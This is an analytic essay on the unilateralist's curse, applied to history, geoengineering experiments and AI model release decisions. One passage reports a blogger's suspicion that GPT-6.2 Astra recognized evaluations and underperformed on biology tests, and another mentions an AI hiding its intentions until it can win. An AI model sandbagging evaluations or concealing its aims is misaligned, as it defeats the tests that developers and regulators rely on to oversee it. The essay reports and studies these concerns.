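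McLennan's result guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that anyone will find it. It also depends on common aims. When laboratories differ in values or want to beat one another, a departure can be good for one and bad for the rest, so a good equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

### Whether people reason this way

To follow the theory, people must learn from a situation that hasn't happened yet, and experiments suggest that most of them do this badly. In 1994 the economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published an experiment in which a buyer bids for a company worth 50% more to him than to its owner. The owner knows what the company is worth to him, but the buyer knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from 1.50 to 6.00. A computer plays the owner and sells whenever the bid covers that value. A successful bid of 4.00 is therefore bad news, because it rules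 out all the companies worth more than 4.00 to the owner.

A buyer who allows for this should bid 3.00, while one who overlooks it should bid 3.56. Cohen and Li (2026) reanalyzed the results in *Cursed Rationalizability* and report that participants bid 3.78 on average.

Eagerness alone doesn't explain these bids, because participants bid too little in a second version, where the value to the owner ran from 0.50 to 1.00. There a higher bid secures better companies, and a buyer who overlooks this would bid 0.81 instead of the correct 1.00. Participants bid 0.74 on average. In a third version, buyers should bid 2.00 whether or not they overlook the link between bids and company quality, and participants bid 2.03. Cohen and Li conclude that the bids fit players who understand how others behave but neglect what that behavior reveals about their own payoffs. This neglect favors blocking in the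 spoiler case and acting where any one actor can go ahead alone. In the experiments described earlier, Lewis and colleagues likewise found that people acted for a group without enough regard for what others might know.

The difficulty may have little to do with other people. Cohen and Li describe an experiment in which Gary Charness and Dan Levin replaced the seller with a card that the bidder turned over. Participants still overbid. When the researchers recast a simpler version as an explicit choice between lotteries, most of the overbidding disappeared. People seem to have trouble thinking through hypothetical cases, and to do better when somebody lays the cases out. Before a release, a laboratory could write down what it would conclude about its tests if it learned that every competitor with a similar model had decided against publishing.

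Experience does not reliably prevent the winner's curse. According to Cohen and Li, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did as badly as students in the laboratory. In another experiment, two bidders each saw one of two random numbers between 1 and 4 and competed for an object worth the sum. The equilibrium bid was twice one's own number, while a bidder who ignored what winning reveals would bid their own number plus 2.5. Inexperienced bidders' choices were statistically indistinguishable from this naive bid. Experienced bidders had moved toward the equilibrium but were still closer to the naive bid.

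Experiments on juries are more encouraging. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people voted by majority or unanimity, sometimes after discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. The theory also predicts that unanimity will convict more innocent defendants than majority rule, but McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found in the working-paper version, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions*, that it convicted fewer. They could explain both results by allowing for individual mistakes.

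Random error makes a harmful release more likely when any one laboratory can publish. If each of 15 laboratories publishes by misjudgment or accident 2% of the time, at least one will publish 26% of the time, however well they reason otherwise. When a jury must be unanimous, random error instead protects the defendant, because a single stray vote for acquittal blocks a conviction.

The strongest evidence that real organizations can correct for the curse comes from the oil industry. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) compared bids in federal auctions of offshore drilling rights between 1954 and 1970 with what the tracts turned out to be worth. The bids were largely consistent with companies understanding the winner's curse, which fits the earlier suggestion that firms lost money on crowded tracts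 because they had expected fewer rivals. The paper also tested the prediction that a company may bid less aggressively when it expects more competition, the auction counterpart of raising the threshold as the number of actors grows.

Oil companies, though, bid repeatedly under the same rules and drilled the tracts they won, so they could learn from their mistakes. An AI laboratory makes few comparable decisions and rarely finds out whether a project it abandoned would have done good. In that respect it is more like the construction managers in an unfamiliar experiment.

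Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that the full calculation is usually feasible, since people have limited powers of computation and the value of a real project seldom comes as a single number. A laboratory can use a cruder version by asking why nobody else has acted, and demanding stronger evidence the more competitors have considered the same step and declined. This will usually shift its decision in the right direction, but it doesn't show how large the adjustment should be. A laboratory that overestimates how many competitors considered the step, or how good their tests were, will hold back projects that were worth carrying out.

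## How often unilateral action has done harm

History has many cases of unilateral action that we can compare with the model, but we can't tell from them how often such action does harm. People mainly record unilateral acts that turn out very well or very badly, and projects that everyone dropped leave little trace. We can still use well-documented cases to answer narrower questions, especially whether the other people who could have acted had considered it and declined.

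### Four lone acts

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two wild rabbits shipped from England to Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting and a touch of home. Bostrom and colleagues give this as their clearest example of a unilateral act that went badly. Australia's mild winters let the rabbits breed all year, and *Rooting Out Invasive Species* reports that within a decade they numbered in the millions, eating slow-growing native plants and exposing the topsoil to erosion.

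The harm is beyond dispute, but the case fits the model poorly. Many people could have imported wild rabbits, yet there is little sign that they considered it and decided against it. Settlers of the time introduced and removed species "with impunity", according to *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia*. They had also kept domestic rabbits since 1788, and *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* notes that these had spread only locally. A neighbor whom Austin had asked for advice might well have agreed with him, in which case nearly everyone shared his error and a vote would not have caught it. Stopping Austin might not have been enough either, since someone else could have released rabbits. Hunters also introduced foxes, releasing them near Geelong, in Victoria, at least five times between 1845 and 1873, according to *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes*,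 and Australia now has more than 7.2 million of them.

The hydrogen bomb case looks more like the curse. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build a bomb, but they thought secrecy was worse, because it let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The US government won a court order against the article in 1979, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

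Four refusals to publish and one publication match the model's pattern, but the refusals are weak evidence that publishing was wrong. A government with the bomb benefits when others don't have it, so it would have kept the secret whatever it thought about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to judge whether the magazine made a mistake.

Daniel Ellsberg's case is more awkward for Bostrom and colleagues. In 1971 he was a military analyst who gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues assume that most people with the clearance to read the study thought a leak would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. They suggest that he could have imagined a wider electorate that included the many outsiders who would have favored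 publication. This gives the answer most people now want, but the outsiders could not have judged the study without reading it, and an actor who may choose his own electorate can usually find one that agrees with him.

The most recent of the four cases is the best documented. By the summer of 2016, David Evans, a microbiologist at the University of Alberta, and a colleague had synthesized horsepox virus. Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work, hoping to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global campaign eradicated it. Critics feared that publishing the method would make it easier to re-create smallpox.

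Evans sat on the World Health Organization (WHO) committee that oversees all research on the remaining smallpox stocks. Inglesby (2018) complains in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that Evans didn't ask for the committee's approval and told it about the work only afterwards. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending his first meeting of the committee, called the work "a unilateral act" in NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Evans disputes that he kept the work from the WHO. In 2015 he told another WHO working group that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesizing a pox virus.

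Evans and his colleagues wrote that the only known natural specimen was unavailable. But NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one and would have supplied it for research. Evans had traced it in 2014, but he worried that a forgotten restriction on its use might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. The head of Tonix said he had not known about the specimen and would not have wanted the synthesis if he had, although he later saw commercial advantages in the synthetic virus. It's quite possible that a frank conversation between the two men would have prevented the dispute.

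A couple of journals then turned the paper down, at least one noting that it would raise biosecurity concerns. But as Inglesby points out, a paper needs only one willing journal, and *PLOS One* accepted it. Seven reviewers on the journal's committee for risky research discussed it by email for a couple of weeks, without consulting outside security experts. Several people wrote to the journal urging it not to publish, and one letter included a request to at least hold back some details during a wider discussion. The committee's chair, Grant McFadden, said that the work built on methods already in the open literature, but Endy disagreed that the advance was minor.

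*Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis 2018) asked whether the horsepox episode was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred pursues research that ought to be left alone. The publication fits that description well, because several editors considered the same paper and the most favorable judgment decided the outcome. The decision to make the virus fits less well, because commercial interests influenced it. Nobody is known to have misused the paper, but this offers little reassurance because the feared harm is rare and the information stays public. The episode may also have made the next one easier. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesized vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz 2020) observed that no one seemed to take note.

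### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main historical objection to their own principle of conformity, which holds that actors should become less willing to act alone. They write that if one were to "backtest" the principle, it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off under it. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved and whose institutions tried to stop them. In the 2013 version of their paper, they conceded that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

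The LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives more examples of people who did good by acting alone: Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false. It argues that the record should favor such people because much already holds them back. People conform by reflex and stay loyal to their group, dissenters may lose their funding, promotion or lives, and, above all, better ways of doing things are hard to find. A general rule of deference would hold lone actors back further, so the essay recommends arguing from the specific harms of a specific act instead. It accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says people already understand those dangers and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The horsepox case partly supports this, because the people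 who went ahead had a product to sell. But the dangers were understood well enough that a committee existed to guard against them, and that did not stop the work.

Bostrom and colleagues first reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the good outcomes may have been more extreme but less frequent than the bad ones. Counting famous mavericks is therefore a poor method, but this doesn't refute the objection, because a few enormous successes can outweigh many modest failures.

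Their better reply is that a bias can have good effects and still be a bias. Suppose scholars in past centuries were far too deferential, for reasons unrelated to the curse. Because the curse pushes people toward action, it would have brought these scholars closer to the right amount of independence, and correcting only the curse would have made things worse.

The threshold model from the previous section shows how large this effect could be. Four laboratories did best in that model by publishing only when their estimates were above 1. If fear of ridicule or punishment already keeps them from publishing below 1, they need no further correction. If they add another point of caution because of the curse, they publish only above 2, and their average result falls from 0.33 to 0.23, the same as if they had used no caution at all.

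The principle of conformity is worth following only where existing pressures are too weak to offset the curse. Bostrom and colleagues think this is more true of modern science than of science in Galileo's day, because scientists now win prizes for being original and first. That is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the remaining pressure to conform is.

Some of the famous cases may also be irrelevant. In a comment under the essay, one reader argues that neither Galileo nor Ellsberg shared an idea of the common good with the people around him, as the curse assumes. The Church had different values from Galileo's modern admirers, and many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. Tubman and Schindler are clearer cases, since slaveholders and Nazis were not fellow altruists who made a lower estimate of the value of rescue. Petrov did face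 a question of fact, but he helped by holding back a warning, so he is an example of useful blocking. Of the essay's additions, Semmelweis comes closest to an honest disagreement about how to achieve a shared aim. He thought doctors who washed their hands would kill fewer patients, and his colleagues doubted him. But he could test his idea on a single ward and count the deaths, whereas nobody can publish a weapon design on a trial basis.

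This sorting is only of limited help to defenders of the curse, because an actor in the middle of a dispute often can't tell whether the others are mistaken, compromised or right. Ellsberg would have needed to know which before deciding how much weight to give their silence.

### What institutions catch and what they miss

Armstrong explains the mixed record differently, arguing that societies have already met many of the problems that lone actors cause and have built institutions to contain them. He compares this with the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke's view that traditions hold a collective wisdom, but adds that one need not accept Burke's philosophy to see that institutions adapt to past trouble. Markets even depend on overconfidence. Most people who start a company on an idea that others think worthless will fail, but the rest of society benefits from the few who succeed,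 so it is good that they try. Courts, politics and academic debate also make use of people's biases by setting those biases against each other.

On this view the curse matters where such defenses are missing, and Armstrong names three kinds of situation. The first is tail risk, which societies prepare for badly because extreme disasters are so rare. His example is research that alters flu viruses to study how dangerous they could become. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with closely aligned priorities, and general appeals to the value of knowledge. These are normal scientific safeguards, but nobody had designed them for a possible pandemic. The horsepox paper later went through a similar process. University officers approved the work under Canadian biosafety rules, but, as Inglesby says, the main danger was what the paper would teach its readers,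 not a laboratory accident.

The second situation is weak regulation. Governments in the 1920s could not have caught a pollutant such as lead in gasoline, so the designer of leaded gasoline should have taken much more care. Austin's rabbits are another example. Armstrong thinks governments now do better, but says companies must take responsibility themselves when they know the regulator is corrupt, captured or badly run.

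New technologies are the third case, because governments seldom regulate them in advance. The risk is low if somebody can quickly correct a mistake, so small firms can worry less. A large technology company, however, can release a product to a huge number of people at once. If the product is popular but seriously harms one group, for instance by automating an entire profession, governments are unlikely to take it away. Armstrong thinks such a company should therefore distrust its own first estimate, though it may still decide to go ahead.

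Armstrong put future artificial intelligence, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups. The objection based on past mavericks is weakest in these areas, which he singled out because past experience is a poor guide to them. Readers of the LessWrong essay argued over the same point. One wrote that lone action may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technologies can do lasting damage to everyone. Another replied that people in every age could have made the same claim.

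### A world that anyone can cool

Experiments can show what would have happened if the lone actor had not acted, which historical cases never can. Economists have used experiments to study one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

The theory comes from Weitzman (2015), *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. The world does too little to cut greenhouse gases because each country would rather let others pay, which is the free-rider problem. Cooling the planet with particles has the opposite problem. It would cost perhaps $8 billion a year, so any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. The country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone, and Weitzman calls that country a free driver.

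In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested this with 144 students at the University of Bologna. Each pair of students represented a country, and six pairs made up a world. The instructions never mentioned the climate. In each of 15 rounds, every pair received 150 tokens and could buy units of cooling for 4 tokens each. The units bought by all six pairs were added together. Two pairs wanted a total of 2 units, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each pair lost 10 tokens for every unit the total was above or below its ideal.

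The best total for the group is 6 units. A seventh unit helps two pairs and hurts four, a net loss of 20 tokens before counting its price. But a pair that wants 10 units gains 10 tokens from the extra unit and pays only 4, so it keeps buying. The predicted total is therefore 10, and the students averaged 9.8. The pairs who wanted the most bought 86% of the units.

In a second version, pairs could also pay to undo the cooling.

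| | Cooling only | Cooling and undoing |
|---|---|---|
| Average total (best for the group: 6) | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Predicted earnings, as a share of the best possible | 87% | 67% |
| Actual earnings, as a share of the best possible | 82% | 34% |
| Average earnings of a pair wanting 2 | 70 | 33 |
| Average earnings of a pair wanting 6 | 109 | 67 |
| Average earnings of a pair wanting 10 | 115 | 23 |

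The basic model of the curse leaves out the tug-of-war that can follow when actors are able to undo one another's work. When pairs in the experiment could do this, the average total was almost perfect, but totals varied widely between rounds. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, at or below zero in about 23%, and at 15 or more in about 16%. Some of the loss came from pairs spending tokens to cancel each other out, but twice as much came from this variation, which the theory had not predicted. Even the pairs who wanted the most moderate outcome did worse than when the free drivers had their way. The belief that others can always reverse a mistake may therefore be a poor reason for acting alone.

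*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 192 students at the University of Wyoming, who played as individuals in groups of three and met new partners each round. The groups cooled too much in every version, but players were less extreme than theory predicts. Players who wanted the most cooling usually bought less than their ideal, while the others bought a little instead of nothing. Abatayo and colleagues had suspected that unequal wealth would make free driving worse. Cherry and colleagues found slightly less cooling when players had unequal budgets, but they assigned the budgets without regard to who wanted the most cooling, and wealth and climate risk may be related among real countries. Another follow-up, *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues), let players pay one another to hold back, which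 helped only modestly.

These students disagreed about what they wanted, not about the effects of cooling, so the experiments don't test whether the most extreme member of a group with a shared aim is wrong. The closest laboratory evidence on that is still Lewis, Allen and colleagues' study of lone action and Cohen and Li's reanalysis of overbidding.

When countries want different amounts of cooling, Weitzman proposes a voting rule in which the required majority rises with the harm of too much cooling relative to too little. Suppose too much cooling hurts a country three times as much as too little. One more unit then benefits the group only if more than three-quarters of the countries want it, so a three-quarters majority should have to approve each increase. In the Bologna game, where too much and too little were equally harmful, a simple majority would have stopped at 6. Weitzman concedes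 that his result depends on very strong assumptions. Such a rule also binds only those who accept it, and the students had no way to enforce one. Real countries can threaten sanctions, and Abatayo and colleagues accept that the fear of retaliation, even by military force, might restrain a free driver.

### Founding another laboratory

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium might lead to a bomb of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on such a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb.

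Critics of OpenAI make a similar complaint about its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. In May of that year, Altman wrote in an email to Musk, later disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against the company, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, says OpenAI's launch wrecked an early spirit of cooperation in the field by turning the question into who would own the technology.

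The argument resumed when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei speaks of a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier can study the most capable systems and push its rivals to match its safety practices. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, regards Anthropic as one more company in the race.

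Neither founding fits the simple model. Altman compared OpenAI with a future in which Google alone built powerful AI. As in the earlier example of laboratories that prefer their own release to a rival's, that comparison justifies acting first only if it stops the rival, and OpenAI did not stop Google. When OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became a sensation at the end of 2022, Google announced a rival within about ten weeks, which supports Yudkowsky's view that another entrant speeds everyone up. Altman's side can answer that Google was building powerful AI anyway, and that without OpenAI the public would have learned about it later and had fewer companies to choose from. Both claims depend on how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI, which nobody can observe.

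Asking the people who run AI laboratories would not settle whether founding those laboratories did harm, because people who thought another laboratory was a bad idea mostly didn't start one. The founders needed consent only from their donors and investors, and there was no equivalent of the WHO's smallpox committee for them to bypass.

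## AI model releases decided one developer at a time

A developer must decide whether to release each model it trains, to whom and in what form. It can keep the model for its own staff, share it with a few trusted testers, sell access through a website that filters requests, or publish the model's weights, its trained parameters. The first three choices leave the developer some control, since it can tighten the filters, close an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that anyone can then cheaply remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them this way by accident.

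A developer also can't take back a demonstration like the one OpenAI gave with o1. Even if a company announces a model and then withholds it, its rivals have learned that the result is achievable.

Developers know much more about how a model performs in tests than about what other people will do with it, and even the tests can conflict. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the company's safety documentation, which included conflicting results on whether the model had become more useful for biological weapons. OpenAI's own tests showed very little change. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. OpenAI also reported more signs than before that the model recognized when it was being evaluated, and Mowshowitz suspects that this led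 it to hold back on the biology tests. If he's right, every developer that relies on such tests will underestimate the risk, and pooling their results won't correct the error.

A developer can also reverse a decision to hold back a model, but not a decision to publish it, so each time it reconsiders a harmful model it has another chance to publish by mistake. In the earlier example, a laboratory deciding alone publishes a harmful model (V = −1) 15.9% of the time. If it instead decides once a quarter for a year, with a fresh error each time, the chance that it has published by the end of the year is 49.9%, the same as for four laboratories deciding once each. Real reviews reuse most of the old evidence, so the true figure would be lower.

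### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI tried a compromise in 2019. On February 14 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, and said it would not yet publish the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a version less than a tenth of the size and watched for misuse. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model on November 5, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

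Other people could copy the model in the meantime, because OpenAI had described its method in a paper. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would publish his version. He decided not to after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, because he wanted to support a norm of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. They argued that their work was easy to repeat and that researchers needed large models to learn to detect machine-written text.

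OpenAI's restriction therefore lasted nearly nine months officially and about six in practice. Several groups could publish, and the least worried of them did, as the model of the curse predicts. Rivalry explains much less of what happened, since neither Leahy nor the Brown graduates were competing for customers. But the harm OpenAI feared never became obvious, so the graduates may have estimated the risk better than OpenAI did.

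### Claude Mythos Preview and its followers

When Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported that month that the model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. TechInformed describes the attack as having 32 steps.

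A competitor had a comparable model within weeks. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank them, because two equally able models would show a gap at least this wide in about a quarter of such comparisons. Both models were well ahead of the trend AISI had estimated in February, when the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

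By the end of July, anyone could download a model that could sometimes do the same. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Before it did, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model jointly with AISI and found it well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators gave it initial access to the network.

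Anthropic's restriction thus kept this level of capability out of general circulation for at most about three and a half months, and a rival developer had it after about one month. This fits broader estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models generally lag the frontier by about four months. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

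Those figures may make the open models look better than they are. AISI found a larger gap outside its narrow cyber tasks, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open models generalize less well. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.) But AISI also warned, as The Decoder reports, of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and an open model that can break into unpatched systems is dangerous even if it doesn't match the best closed one.

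On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what anyone could do with an open-weight model of equal ability, not what an ordinary customer could do with these models. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026. If open-weight models still lag by four to seven months, one of equal ability will arrive between January and April 2027.

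### What a delay buys

Withholding a model protects the public only until another developer releases a similar one, so the delay is usually shorter than planned. Suppose a developer plans to withhold a model for six months. Each rival takes six months on average to build a similar model, has the same chance of finishing in any month, and releases the model as soon as it is finished. The delay then lasts 3.8 months on average with one rival and 1.2 months with five.

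The value of those months depends on how fast defenders can use them. Defenders with early access to a model that finds software flaws might repair half of the remaining serious ones every three months. Protection against a new virus takes much longer, so in the last column of the table the danger halves only every two years. These figures are illustrative.

| Rivals | Average delay achieved, of six months planned | Danger removed in that time, if defenders halve it every three months | Danger removed, if defenders halve it every two years |
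|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 months | 58% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.6 months | 45% | 7% |
| 5 | 1.2 months | 24% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.6 months | 13% | 2% |

A short delay can thus be worthwhile for software but nearly useless for biology. A delay is also useless if the developer withholds the model from defenders. Anthropic's arrangement gave a head start only to the defenders it selected. A small hospital outside that group benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but it can't use the model to check its own systems.

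Delaying a model's release may have a larger effect if it also slows the followers, which depends on whether their work starts when they get access to the model. Suppose that makers of open models need five months from the day they can use the leading model to produce their own version. Withholding the leading model for three months then pushes the open version back from month five to month eight. If they are working from their own research and would finish in month five anyway, the delay doesn't change when the open version arrives.

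AISI measures the lag from the closed model's release, which doesn't show which of the two cases is right, and the other evidence is mixed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, in this case Anthropic's. If that is true, how soon others catch up depends partly on when a developer opens its model to customers. But Moonshot presumably had no access to Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 still completed the attack once. Moonshot may have trained it on the outputs of weaker models that were on sale, or may have needed little help.

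### Error or rivalry

The curse and the race explain different parts of this sequence. The basic model of the curse assumes that each laboratory sees only its own test results, which was no longer quite true by the summer of 2026. Government evaluators had run the same exercise on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot and published the results, so the three companies could compare their models' abilities. Kimi K3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, which may be partly why Moonshot felt free to publish it.

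Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has such a model. Developers can only estimate this, their estimates vary widely, and the developer most confident in the defenders is likely to publish first. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as more developers have such a model. One developer had a model able to finish The Last Ones in April, two did by May, and at least three did by July. With the same figures as before, going from one developer to two nearly doubles the chance of a harmful release, even if no developer becomes less careful.

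Competition better explains when companies release models and what they withhold. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) observed that American companies were converging on publishing weaker models while selling access to their best. OpenAI released its first open language model in about five years two days before the stronger GPT-5. Meta, long a champion of open models, delayed its largest one and cited new safety concerns. A company that publishes only older models gives away little that is dangerous or that it could have sold, so the pattern fits both caution and self-interest.

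The two motives are hardest to tell apart after a rival's release. Once GPT-5.5 could carry out the same attack, withholding Mythos Preview protected fewer people. At that point, a developer that cared only about the common good might reasonably have relaxed its limits, and so might one that cared only about market share. Outsiders learn more from the months before a rival's release, when withholding a model both reduces sales and protects people.

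### The quarrel over open weights

Kimi K3 also set off a political dispute. Its performance, close to that of the best American models, triggered an industry campaign to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On July 24 a group of companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict such models. It began with 77 signatories, by PPC Land's count, and eventually had more than 200, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

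The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede "real and distinct risks", including that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but write that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few closed suppliers would create single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

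Amodei replied on July 27 on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries most that authoritarian governments will build the strongest models, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether they publish them. His second worry is misuse, which he thinks is harder to prevent with open models because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. He argues that banning American businesses from using open models would not help, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He instead calls for limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

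The two sides agree that published weights cannot be recalled and that open models should not be banned. They disagree about whether wide access favors defenders. Amodei thinks it "at least as likely" that the opposite will be true. In biology, for example, he writes that a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while mounting a defense would take years at best. He wants models tested before release to settle the question.

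Waiting for a "demonstrated" harm works when a maker can recall its product. Open weights can't be recalled once they have spread, so a rule made after the harm could only stop later models. This favors testing before release. Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global and that the Chinese government would need to take part, which he thinks may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. If China refused, American tests would constrain American developers but not Chinese models such as the next Kimi.

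David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, rejects compulsory testing for a similar reason. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licenses. He predicts long queues for model approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same rules. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the security concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favor the largest companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

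Companies on both sides have a financial interest in the positions they took. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Google and OpenAI signed the letter and still keep their strongest models closed, which suggests that signing committed them to little. Mowshowitz makes roughly this complaint, more scornfully, in *AI #179 Part 2*. He also quotes the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who called the letter "pushback against an agenda that mostly doesn't exist". Mowshowitz thinks frontier models with open weights cannot be made safe, because users can always remove the restrictions. He expected open models to match Mythos within a year.

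In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten accepts much of the danger of open weights but would not fight over them now. He puts the closed models' lead at about six months. He expects the first serious misuse to be limited, such as criminals hacking companies or an anthrax attack killing two people instead of one, and he expects governments to react harshly to it. He therefore thinks AI safety campaigners should save their political capital for dangers that give no warning, above all an AI that hides its intentions until it can win. The main weakness of this argument, he admits, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the small disaster may not come before the large one. The model that causes the first disaster will also stay in circulation after the law changes.

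### Stopping alone

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge that the company would pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes sense if all that matters is how much time a delay gains the public. A developer with five equal rivals gains the public about a month by stopping, and it loses customers. But if every developer followed the same rule, none would stop when the competition was close, which is when they have the least time for testing. The rule also requires a company to know whether it is ahead, and it can't tell that from 6 successes in 10 attempts against a rival's 3 in 10.

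The old pledge had another use that the arithmetic leaves out. If developers are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, a public promise gives rivals a reason for trust. Anthropic's defenders can fairly answer that a promise reassures nobody if competitors expect the company to break it under pressure. The company may at least keep a conditional promise.

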